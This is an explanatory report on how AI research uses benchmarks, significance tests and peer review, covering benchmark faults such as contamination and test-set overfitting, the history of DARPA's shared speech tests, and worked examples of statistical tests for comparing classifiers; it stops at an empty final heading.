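# How benchmarks, significance tests and peer review are adopted, misused and corrected in AI research

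## Benchmarks, significance tests and peer review: what they are and how they go wrong

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) judge new systems mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some also run a significance test, which calculates how easily chance alone could produce the difference between two scores. The last step is peer review, in which other researchers read the paper and decide whether a conference or journal should publish it.

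A hypothetical example shows how the three fit together. A team trains a language model and scores it on a benchmark of 500 questions. The model gets 400 right, or 80%, while a rival model scores 79%. The team writes a paper saying that its model beats the rival and submits it to a conference.

### From a test set to a published claim

The 500 questions are a test set, which the team keeps out of training and uses only to score the system. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of a benchmark: a problem, data split into training and test parts, a metric and a leaderboard. The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number, here the share of right answers. The leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by that number, and the best score reported so far is the state of the art. This arrangement owes much to what researchers now call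 the common task framework, a shared task with shared data and a neutral scorer, which the US defence research agency DARPA adopted in the late 1980s. Beating the state of the art has since become the usual way to justify a new method. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they take from Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

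The team uses the score on these 500 questions to estimate how the model would do on all questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to be reliable. The test data must have played no part in making the model, the questions must be drawn independently from one population, and there must be enough of them.

The paper then goes to the conference's programme committee, the researchers the organisers appoint to review submissions and choose among them. Its members usually judge from the paper alone and do not repeat the experiments. If the team tried nine other versions of the model and left them out of the paper, the reviewers cannot tell.

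### What a one-point lead is worth

Suppose someone had drawn the 500 questions at random from a very large pool. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The typical size of this chance error is the standard error. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. With p = 0.80 and n = 500 this comes to about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the model's long-run score could plausibly lie anywhere between 76.5% and 83.5%.

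The rival's score also has a standard error. If the two models answered separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 2.5 points, so the interval for the one-point lead runs from roughly −4 to +6. A significance test summarizes the same comparison as a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. Here it is about 0.7. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the two models are equally good. By the usual convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and the team would have needed a lead of about five points to reach that threshold.

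In practice, both models usually answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference question by question, which removes the shared part of the noise. If the models' per-question scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.8 points. The models would then disagree on about 81 questions, with the team's model right on 43 and the rival's on 38, which is still very weak evidence that the team's model is better.

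Miller also gives an invented example that compares two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three benchmarks. The only significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on a benchmark with 5,000 questions. A hasty reader would pick Dreadnought, which leads by about three points on the other two benchmarks. But one of these has only 164 questions, and the other repeats 250 questions in several languages, which provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On a real reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of related questions tripled the standard error. Under fairly favourable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point gap four times out of five, and about 9,000 to detect a one-point gap as reliably.

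Even a careful calculation of this kind leaves out the randomness in training. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so a different seed produces a different model with a different score.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

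### How a score misleads

More questions would shrink the standard error but leave several other faults. Suppose the team had trained ten versions of its model and kept the one that did best on the 500 questions. Even if all ten were equally good, with a long-run score of 80% and independent chance errors, the best score would average close to 83%. (The effect is smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong.) This is test-set overfitting, which means choosing methods because they suit one particular test set, so that scores exceed performance on new data. A whole field can overfit even if no single team does so to excess. Bean and colleagues point out that when many people work to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it.

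Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. If 50 of the 500 questions had been on a web page in the training data, and the model had memorised them, its score would rise from 80% to 82% with no gain in ability. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that models tend to score higher on contaminated questions and lower on questions with two or more writing errors. The two faults can therefore partly offset each other in the total score, so a plausible total doesn't show that the test is sound.

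Selective reporting means running several variants or tests and publishing only the favourable results. If a team compared two equally good models on ten unrelated benchmarks, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40%, and the team could report only that result. A milder bias is very common. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, observe that most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce a new method, and that they usually favour it. One reason is that researchers know their own method better than its competitors.

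Sometimes the answer key or the grading is at fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks item by item. One problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth resting on top, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the automatic grader compared the form of the two expressions and gave it zero. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the experts blamed the benchmark or the grader for 148 of the 152 cases they examined. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction.

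Some of that last jump may come from how the questions were chosen for checking, though the faults themselves are real. The corrected score covers 116 of the original 202 questions, and the experts had looked only at questions that the model failed in every attempt, so they would find faults that lowered its score but miss any that raised it.

Faulty items are also especially common among those that models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a human relabelling of the validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, the share was 61%. Researchers who build a "hard" benchmark from the items current models fail will therefore collect many errors along with the difficult cases. New benchmarks can also inherit errors, and *Auditing LLM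 Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes in older benchmarks that reappeared unchanged in newer ones built from them.

Finally, a team may draw too broad a claim from a sound test. If the 500 questions are school arithmetic, the score does not support the claim that the model "reasons better". Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review came with any evidence of construct validity.

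Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. They require that the score and a set of stated assumptions together imply the claim being made. The claim that a model is better at questions like these requires the three statistical conditions given earlier. To claim that it is better at reasoning, one must also argue that these questions represent reasoning and that the model would do better on other reasonable tests of reasoning.

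### Goodhart's law and its limits

Many critics of benchmarks cite Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

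*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work about AI, argues that a score stops reflecting ability when developers train models on data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune models to the tastes of human raters. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the problem is more basic, because training a deep-learning model means optimising a numerical cost function, so the measure is the target from the start.

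Taken literally, the law is too strong, and it lumps together different mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) names four, following the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the "regressional" form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get good players on average but seldom the best ones. In the "extremal" form, the correlation may fail altogether at extreme values. In the "causal" form, someone raises the measure without affecting the goal, as thick soles would add height but no skill. In the "adversarial" form, the only one that requires gaming, people who stand to gain deliberately manipulate the measure.

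The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the discrepancy, and examine what happens to G as one selects for higher M. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers fades very slowly. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of G, the top scorers are mostly the cases with the largest errors, and the correlation can turn negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm.

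*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a "benign" case. If the goal (G) and the discrepancy between score and goal (ξ) are normally distributed, and the goal has more variance, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers still goes to zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising. When G and ξ are independent, about Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)) of a very high score reflects the goal. For example, if true differences between models have four times the variance of the errors, about four fifths of an extreme lead is real.

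The chance error in a 500-question test is mostly mild. Picking the best of ten models inflates the winning score, but the winner will usually be a decent model. A leaked answer key is more serious because it can raise a weak model's score by twenty points. So competition on a benchmark does not by itself make the benchmark worthless. The harm depends on what kind of error the competitors are exploiting.

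### Honest mistakes, gaming and correction

A team that reports a one-point lead without a standard error because everyone around it does the same is honestly misapplying the method, while a team that tests ten versions and hides nine to top a leaderboard is gaming it. The two teams may publish the same number, but they differ in what they knew and intended, which outsiders can rarely establish from the paper.

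Herrmann and colleagues blame the present state of machine-learning research on a general unawareness of what sound experiments require and on pressure to publish positive results, rather than on deliberate acts. But they also think that "SOTA-hacking", arranging experiments so that one's own method sets a new state of the art, has sometimes benefited researchers more than following decades of advice against it. Reviewers add to the pressure when they ask for improved results and show little interest in experiments that only explain something. Error is hard to distinguish from gaming, because a researcher who keeps tuning until the new method wins, and then stops, may not notice having done anything wrong.

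Corrections come in several forms. The easiest to make is a published criticism, such as the review by Bean and colleagues, which obliges nobody to act. A new tool, such as Miller's formulas or a repaired test, makes better practice easier. Ansari and colleagues, for example, had experts fix 29 of 50 questions in a condensed-matter physics benchmark. Conference organisers can go further and make a rule. In the author checklist printed with *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), for instance, authors must state whether they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests with their main results. A rule may carry a sanction such as desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper without judging its scientific merit. Finally, the people who run or use a benchmark can withdraw it.

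Explaining a mistake may be enough to correct it if the mistake was honest, but probably not if people benefit from it, so each case raises the same questions. Who adopted the method, and why? What went wrong, and was it found by the people in charge, a competitor, or an outsider with access to the data? What changed afterwards in how researchers worked, and not just in what they agreed they should do?

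## US speech and language research: how shared tests became a condition of funding

Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on machines to read handwritten letters, and each tested its method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts how Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, tested other people's methods on a single set of characters. They had 50 people write out the 26 letters and ten digits, and converted the 1,800 characters to punched cards that a computer could read. A method by Bledsoe and Browning, with a reported accuracy of 78.4%, scored 19.6% on the new characters. The new handwriting may simply have been harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the inventors had exaggerated, but nobody would have noticed it without shared data.

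Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping, and called it an "incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Bledsoe then trained a method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which Orr and Kang think is the first documented split into training and test data. The practice faded, and Hardt describes benchmarks as hibernating through the 1970s. They returned in speech recognition, mainly because of funding.

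### How language technology lost its funders

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Its chairman, John Pierce, was a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman 2010), an obituary of IBM's leading speech researcher, quotes the letter at length. Pierce compared the field's appeal to investors with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". In his view, the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and the work was "an experience, not an experiment" because nobody learned anything from it.

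Pierce also thought general speech recognition was out of reach. He argued that people on a noisy train can follow their own language because they constantly guess at what they hear, so a general recogniser would need a native speaker's knowledge and intelligence. According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, the letter led Bell Labs to halt its speech recognition research for several years. Most other American groups left the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from one known speaker.

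Researchers could not quickly build the scientific foundations that Pierce found missing, but they could start running proper experiments. Jelinek's group at IBM did so from 1972, comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data and scoring the results automatically.

The rest of AI had no such discipline. According to a history commissioned by DARPA and cited by Koch and Peterson (2024) in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the agency's programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded. They judged it by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings where the grantees had agreed not to embarrass one another. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, add that researchers promised more in each proposal than in the last and declared the old problems solved at the end of each grant. This worked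 until the AI boom of the early 1980s collapsed.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed that research groups compete for the highest accuracy on data they had not seen. Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, took up the idea and organised the first contest in 1987. Liberman and Church, who both knew the programme well, give Wayne most of the credit. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a series of unseen states and learns the probabilities from recordings. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The following year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively.

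### The common task framework, step by step

These contests grew into a routine, the common task framework. One round goes roughly like this:

1. DARPA chooses a task, such as transcribing news broadcasts, and fixes the metric.
2. All the teams get the same training data, here recordings with correct transcripts. DARPA later helped to found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects and distributes such material.
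3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that does not compete, prepares new recordings and sends them out without the transcripts.
4. The teams run their systems and return the output, which NIST scores by the same rule for everyone.
5. The teams meet, compare results and explain their methods.

DARPA gave the grant to the winner but required every team to share its methods at the final meeting. This requirement addressed Pierce's complaint that speech researchers never built on each other's work.

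The metric itself was contentious at first, as John Makhoul, who had worked on BBN's system, recalls in *The 1st Workshop on Benchmarking* (2021). The community soon settled on the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I)/N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript, or reference. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) lists some sentences from Resource Management, an early task made up of questions about naval ships. One is "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?", which has eight words. Suppose a system returns "How many chips were Galveston May the 3rd". It has substituted "chips" for "ships", deleted "in" and inserted "the", so its word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Because insertions count, a very bad system's error rate can exceed 100%. The metric also weights all errors equally, even though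 "chips" changes the meaning of the question and "the" does not.

NIST's own account, *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, reports that the lowest word error rate for news broadcasts fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot on a radio business programme to 13.5% in the 1998 test. The two tests used different broadcasts, so we can't credit the whole drop to better systems. IBM had the best score in 1998, but NIST ran significance tests and found that its lead over a French laboratory and over Cambridge University was not significant. Many later leaderboards omitted such tests. Word error rate also doesn't measure speed. The best system took about 2,000 times as long as the recording, while another, limited to ten times the recording's length, had an error rate of 16.1%.

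NIST also tested how much transcription errors affect searches for news stories. It scored searches by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant stories appear nearer the top of the results. A University of Massachusetts group scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with transcripts from a speech recogniser. Search quality fell only slowly as word error rates rose over a wide range, and it depended most on errors in names and similar expressions. The word error rate was therefore only a rough guide to how useful a transcript would be for search, though it was a fair measure of transcription.

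### What funders and researchers gained

Funders valued the framework mainly as protection. According to Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, no other kind of speech and language programme could have been funded in America at the time. An official who understood nothing about hidden Markov models could still see whether the error rate was falling. Liberman argues that this proof of gradual progress justified steady funding for decades, even before many people wanted a product based on the research.

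Shared tests also helped researchers in ways that DARPA had not particularly planned. In the abstract of a 2011 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman writes that the method began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud", but suggests that its most important effects may have been to lower barriers to entry and speed up communication. A small group no longer had to record and transcribe its own speech, and anyone could quickly find out whether a new idea helped.

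The idea still met resistance. Potential users in government revived Pierce's joke, saying you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. Researchers complained that constant testing was like being back in first grade. Some also doubted the statistical methods that were winning. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and feeling sure that the approach could not be useful. Moore gradually changed his mind after about 1989, partly through meeting Jelinek at DARPA events.

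Church and Hestness report that researchers who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing their own systems every hour. Groups without DARPA money took part in the tests too, which is perhaps the best evidence that the tests had some value to researchers beyond the grants. Most of these recollections come from the winning side, and researchers whose approaches lost might tell the story differently. Makhoul had helped build BBN's model, Liberman founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, and Church was an early champion of statistical methods.

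### The spread to machine learning

Document search researchers had used shared tests since the 1960s, and in 1992 DARPA and NIST started an annual evaluation for the field, the Text Retrieval Conference. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Machine translation eventually got an automatic metric, BLEU.

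Machine learning adopted benchmarks differently. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, argued in a 1988 editorial, "Machine Learning as an Experimental Science", that researchers should run controlled experiments, varying the algorithm or the data and measuring the effect on performance. Langley wanted more than a ranking by accuracy, and Koch and Peterson note that the journal also asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation. Papers of the period often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned well from few examples could look good even if its final accuracy was ordinary.

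At about the same time, David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, set up the UCI repository, a collection of datasets that anyone could download. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), using datasets as benchmarks became central to applied machine learning and remained so for decades.

Like the DARPA programme, the repository gave researchers shared data, but it had no neutral scorer. The correct answers came with the data, and researchers scored their own systems as often as they liked. Hardt writes that statistical practice called for locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers "put them on the internet for everyone to use freely". This was far cheaper and let in many more people, but it relied on researchers' restraint.

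Ellen Voorhees, who runs the Text Retrieval Conference at NIST, warns in *The 1st Workshop on Benchmarking* that the main danger of shared evaluation is overfitting by a whole community. She recommends building several test sets and continuing to update the task. The speech programme had done this. When systems improved on newspaper text read aloud, its managers moved on to real broadcasts with background noise and music, whereas a dataset on a public server has no manager to retire it.

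Some computer makers had already gamed public tests that their sales depended on. At the same workshop, John Mashey, who helped found a benchmarking body for the industry in 1988, recalled that some companies had rigged their compilers (the programs that turn code into machine instructions) to recognise well-known benchmarks and give them special treatment.

Systems that did well on an honest test with hidden data could still disappoint the sponsors who paid for the test. Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's gap", named after the speech researcher Jack Godfrey, who saw systems do much better on standard tests than on the tasks that sponsors cared about. One cause is that test data usually come from the same source as the training data, whereas real users bring new topics and words.

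### Did shared tests narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson think that benchmarking both rescued AI research and narrowed it. They call the field before 1987 a "protoscience", in which rival schools had no agreed way to settle disputes. Judging systems by predictive accuracy alone let researchers make progress without agreeing on what intelligence is. At first this widened the range of methods, since any algorithm with a good score deserved attention. Reviewers and theorists still cared about other things too, such as simplicity, speed and whether people could understand the model.

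Koch and Peterson see a "monoculture" of ever-larger deep learning models after 2012, when a neural network won the contest on the image benchmark ImageNet. If a paper needs a state-of-the-art score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best system. Their evidence includes 45 interviews and a count of 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. From 2013 the number of deep-learning papers rose sharply while the number on other approaches stayed roughly flat, so the other approaches' share of the field shrank.

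The count shows that the field narrowed, but not how much benchmarks contributed. Researchers might have moved to deep learning anyway because it worked better. Koch and Peterson also point to cheap graphics chips, large datasets and technology companies' money. Benchmarks also helped deep learning gain acceptance when it was out of fashion. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around it and thinks the community might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks like ImageNet.

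In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) worry about ideas that are abandoned before they can prove useful. They borrow the biological term exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later proves useful for another, as when some jaw bones of early mammals became parts of the middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if someone keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. Neural networks lost ground to other methods in the late 1990s because they did worse on the benchmarks of the day, and survived because a few researchers persisted. The "exaptation tax" is the paper's term for the loss of ideas that nobody kept working on.

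Lotfi and colleagues raise the objection that nobody can observe the lost ideas, and that their examples are all ideas that eventually succeeded. They reply that we protect biodiversity without knowing which species will turn out to matter. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety, but it provides no estimate of how large the loss is or how much benchmark-driven progress would be worth giving up to avoid it.

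Their more specific argument is about AI safety, where people disagree about what it means for a system to be "aligned" or "interpretable". Whether a photograph contains a bird, by contrast, has a definite answer. If researchers settle early on one score for alignment, they may get very good at raising it before anyone has established that it measures alignment.

The main argument for the framework is its record. Liberman credits it with letting many small improvements accumulate until speech recognition and machine translation were usable, without any major breakthrough and against the expectations of many well-informed people. Lotfi and colleagues accept the statistician David Donoho's explanation that shared data, shared code and open competition make it easy to compare methods and build on them. They also quote Benjamin Recht's qualification that machine learning "fixates on goals where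 hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest.

They would keep benchmarks, but one of their proposals is that conferences rank submissions in several ways, for example by novelty and by benchmark performance, and accept the top papers from each list. Reviewers would then have to judge novelty without a common standard, which has caused problems before. Church and Hestness recall that before the shared tests, computational linguistics was divided into rival schools, and reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the others.

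## Significance tests for comparing learning algorithms

NIST had new recordings and a few finished systems to compare, so it could test whether IBM's lead in 1998 was significant. Researchers who used the UCI repository had a harder question because they wanted to know which learning algorithm was better, not just which trained system, and many of their datasets were too small to spare a separate test set. By the mid-1990s many relied on the t-test, but they often applied it to data that broke its assumptions. In a t-test, the average difference between two methods is significant if it is large enough relative to its standard error.

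### Too many comparisons

Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, describes a study that compared 14 variations of several algorithms with a default classifier on 11 datasets. A classifier is a program that assigns each example to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". The study used 154 t-tests, one for each variation on each dataset, with the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if no real differences existed, about 7.7 of the tests would be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴, or 99.96%.

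To keep the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests at 5%, the researchers would have had to require a p-value below about 0.0003 in each test. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests is called the Bonferroni correction.

Unreported tuning on the test data causes the same problem, because every setting a researcher tries is another experiment, and few researchers keep count. Salzberg cites a survey by Flexer, which found that only three of 43 experimental papers in leading neural-network journals used separate data for tuning. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by setting aside part of the training data, tuning on that as often as they like, and using the test data only once.

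No single team can fix the problem of false positives that arise across a whole field. Suppose 100 researchers independently compare two equally good algorithms, each testing at the 5% significance level. About five will find a significant difference and publish it, while the others move on. Drug researchers would check such a result by repeating the trial on new patients. But a public dataset doesn't change, so repeating the experiment exactly gives the same numbers, even if the original result was due to chance.

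### Overlapping training data

The t-test was also unreliable when researchers compared only two algorithms on one dataset. They usually used ten-fold cross-validation, which involves dividing the data into ten parts, training both algorithms on nine, testing them on the tenth, and repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The t-test treats the ten resulting differences in accuracy as independent measurements.

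The ten differences between two algorithms in ten-fold cross-validation are not independent, because any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, or 89% of their examples. If some quirk of those examples favours algorithm A, it will favour A in nearly every round. The ten differences then agree more closely than differences from fresh data would, so the standard error is too small and the test reports a significant difference too often. Some researchers made the problem worse by repeatedly drawing random splits. Their test sets overlapped too, and the standard error kept shrinking with every split, although they had collected no new data.

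*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) measured how often five tests reported a difference between equally accurate algorithms, which is a Type I error. The t-test on repeated random splits made this error so often that Dietterich advised researchers never to use it. The t-test with ten-fold cross-validation made it only somewhat too often and was the best of the five at detecting real differences.

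Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that researchers can afford to run only once. They train each algorithm on one part of the data, test both on the rest, and count only the examples on which the two classifiers disagree. If A alone is right on n_A examples and B alone on n_B, the statistic is

(|n_A − n_B| − 1)²/(n_A + n_B)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. Salzberg gives an example with 50 disagreements. If A wins 35 of them and B wins 15, the statistic is 19²/50, or 7.2, and the difference is significant. With 30 wins against 20 it is only 1.6.

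Because each algorithm trains only once, McNemar's test does not measure how the result would vary with different training data or a different random seed. Dietterich devised the 5×2 cross-validation test partly for this purpose:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train both algorithms on one half, test them on the other, and record the difference in error rates. Then swap the halves and record a second difference.
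3. Calculate the variance of these two differences.
4. Repeat the procedure with four more random splits, which gives five variances in all.
5. Divide the very first difference by the square root of the average variance, and compare the result with a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.

The two training sets in each split share no examples, but each contains only half the data, which may cause other problems, according to 1998 lecture notes from the University of Auckland. Dietterich recommended the test for algorithms that researchers can run ten times. The test is slightly wasteful because its numerator uses only one of the ten differences, and Ethem Alpaydın published a more robust version the following year.

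Nadeau and Bengio kept the repeated random splits but enlarged the standard error. The ordinary t-test multiplies the variance of the differences by 1/k, where k is the number of splits. Their correction multiplies it by 1/k + n_test/n_train, where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training examples. For ten splits that each hold out a tenth of the data, this raises the standard error by about 45%. Unlike 1/k, the second term does not shrink as researchers add splits.

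### From one dataset to many

All these tests concern a single dataset. Dietterich left open how to tell which algorithm would do better in new domains, and called this "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning".

Janez Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) proposed what became the standard way to test such comparisons. Demšar first surveyed the ICML papers from 1999 to 2003. Of 491 papers, 174 made a relevant comparison of at least two classifiers. Depending on the year, between 26% and 53% of these used some procedure to compare the methods overall. Many ran separate t-tests, sometimes on every pair of algorithms, and only a few papers a year applied the Bonferroni correction. Others counted the datasets on which each algorithm won.

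Some researchers counted only the statistically significant wins, which is no more careful than counting all wins. Demšar gives the example of an algorithm A that beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 independent datasets, but never by a significant margin. Counting only significant wins would give a score of 0–0, even though A is very unlikely to have won all 1,000 times by luck.

Demšar's solution was to treat each dataset as one observation, so the relevant variation is between datasets. Cross-validation is then used only to produce a reliable score for each dataset, and the overlap between training sets no longer distorts the test.

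A t-test across datasets assumes that a one-point gain means the same on an easy dataset as on a hard one, and a single extreme result can distort it. With fewer than about 30 datasets, it also requires the differences to be normally distributed, but there are then too few datasets to check that they are. Demšar therefore recommended the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, published in 1945, which ranks the differences by size instead of using their exact values.

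### The Wilcoxon test, worked through

Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. One version leaves m, the minimum number of training examples in each leaf, at zero. The other chooses m by cross-validation within the training data. The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Rank | Dataset | Difference | m tuned | m = 0 |
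|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Lung cancer | 0.000 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 1.5 | Mushroom | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3.5 | Adult (sample) | +0.005 | 0.768 | 0.763 |
| 3.5 | Iris | −0.005 | 0.931 | 0.936 |
| 5 | Ionosphere | +0.006 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| 6 | Liver disorders | +0.007 | 0.668 | 0.661 |
| 7 | Breast cancer | −0.008 | 0.591 | 0.599 |
| 8 | Voting | +0.009 | 0.981 | 0.972 |
| 9 | Breast cancer Wisconsin | +0.017 | 0.971 | 0.954 |
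| 10 | Wine | +0.021 | 0.978 | 0.957 |
| 11 | Primary tumor | +0.022 | 0.962 | 0.940 |
| 12 | Contraceptive method choice | +0.033 | 0.661 | 0.628 |
| 13 | Rheumatism | +0.047 | 0.666 | 0.619 |
| 14 | Lymphography | +0.063 | 0.838 | 0.775 |

The test ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. Tied differences each get the average of their ranks, so the two zeros get 1.5 each, and Adult and Iris get 3.5 each.

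Next, we add up the ranks for each side. The ranks sum to 91.5 for the ten datasets on which tuning helped and 10.5 for the two on which it hurt. The two ties have ranks totalling 3, which the test splits evenly, so the final sums are 93 and 12. If the two versions were equally good, each sum would be around 52.5. For 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 0.05 level if the smaller sum is 21 or less. It is 12, so we reject the hypothesis that the versions perform equally well.

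An ordinary t-test on the same differences gives a p-value of about 0.014, so the choice of test makes little difference here. It mattered more when Demšar compared pairs of algorithms on 1,000 random selections of ten datasets. The Wilcoxon test almost always rejected the hypothesis of equal performance more often than the t-test, which Demšar took as a sign that real results violate the t-test's assumptions. That is plausible, but a test that rejects more often is not necessarily right more often, and Demšar acknowledges that the correct answer is not well defined for real algorithms.

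### Comparing several algorithms at once

For three or more algorithms, Demšar recommended the Friedman test. It ranks the algorithms on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If R_j is the average rank of algorithm j, k the number of algorithms and N the number of datasets, the statistic is

χ² = (12N/(k(k + 1))) × (ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4)

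Demšar extends the C4.5 example to four versions by adding a second parameter, cf. The average ranks are 3.143 for the default, 2.893 with cf tuned, 2.000 with m tuned and 1.964 with both tuned, which gives χ² = 9.28. A standard adjustment, (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²), converts this to 3.69. That is above the critical value of 2.85, so at least some of the versions differ.

To find out which ones, researchers can use the Nemenyi test. Two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

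CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The constant q grows with the number of algorithms to allow for the larger number of comparisons. For four algorithms at the 0.05 level, q is 2.569, so the critical difference is 1.25. The average ranks of the best and worst versions differ by only 1.179. The Friedman test detects a difference among the versions, but the Nemenyi test is too weak to identify which ones differ. At the 0.10 level, the critical difference falls to 1.12, and the default is significantly worse than the two versions with m tuned.

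Demšar also introduced the critical-difference diagram, which places algorithms on a line by average rank and uses thick bars to join groups whose members do not differ significantly. In the example at the 0.10 level, one bar joins the three tuned versions and another joins the default to the version with only cf tuned. The cf-only version is under both bars because the data are insufficient to show which group it belongs to.

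If the researchers had planned to compare each tuned version only with the default, they would have had three comparisons to correct for instead of six. The result would still depend on which correction they used. Under the common Bonferroni-Dunn test, the version with only m tuned narrowly misses significance, with a gap of 1.143 against a critical difference of 1.16. Under Holm's method, which checks the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold at each step, the same version differs significantly from the default. Each procedure is legitimate, but trying them all and reporting the most favourable one is selective reporting.

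### Testing as ritual

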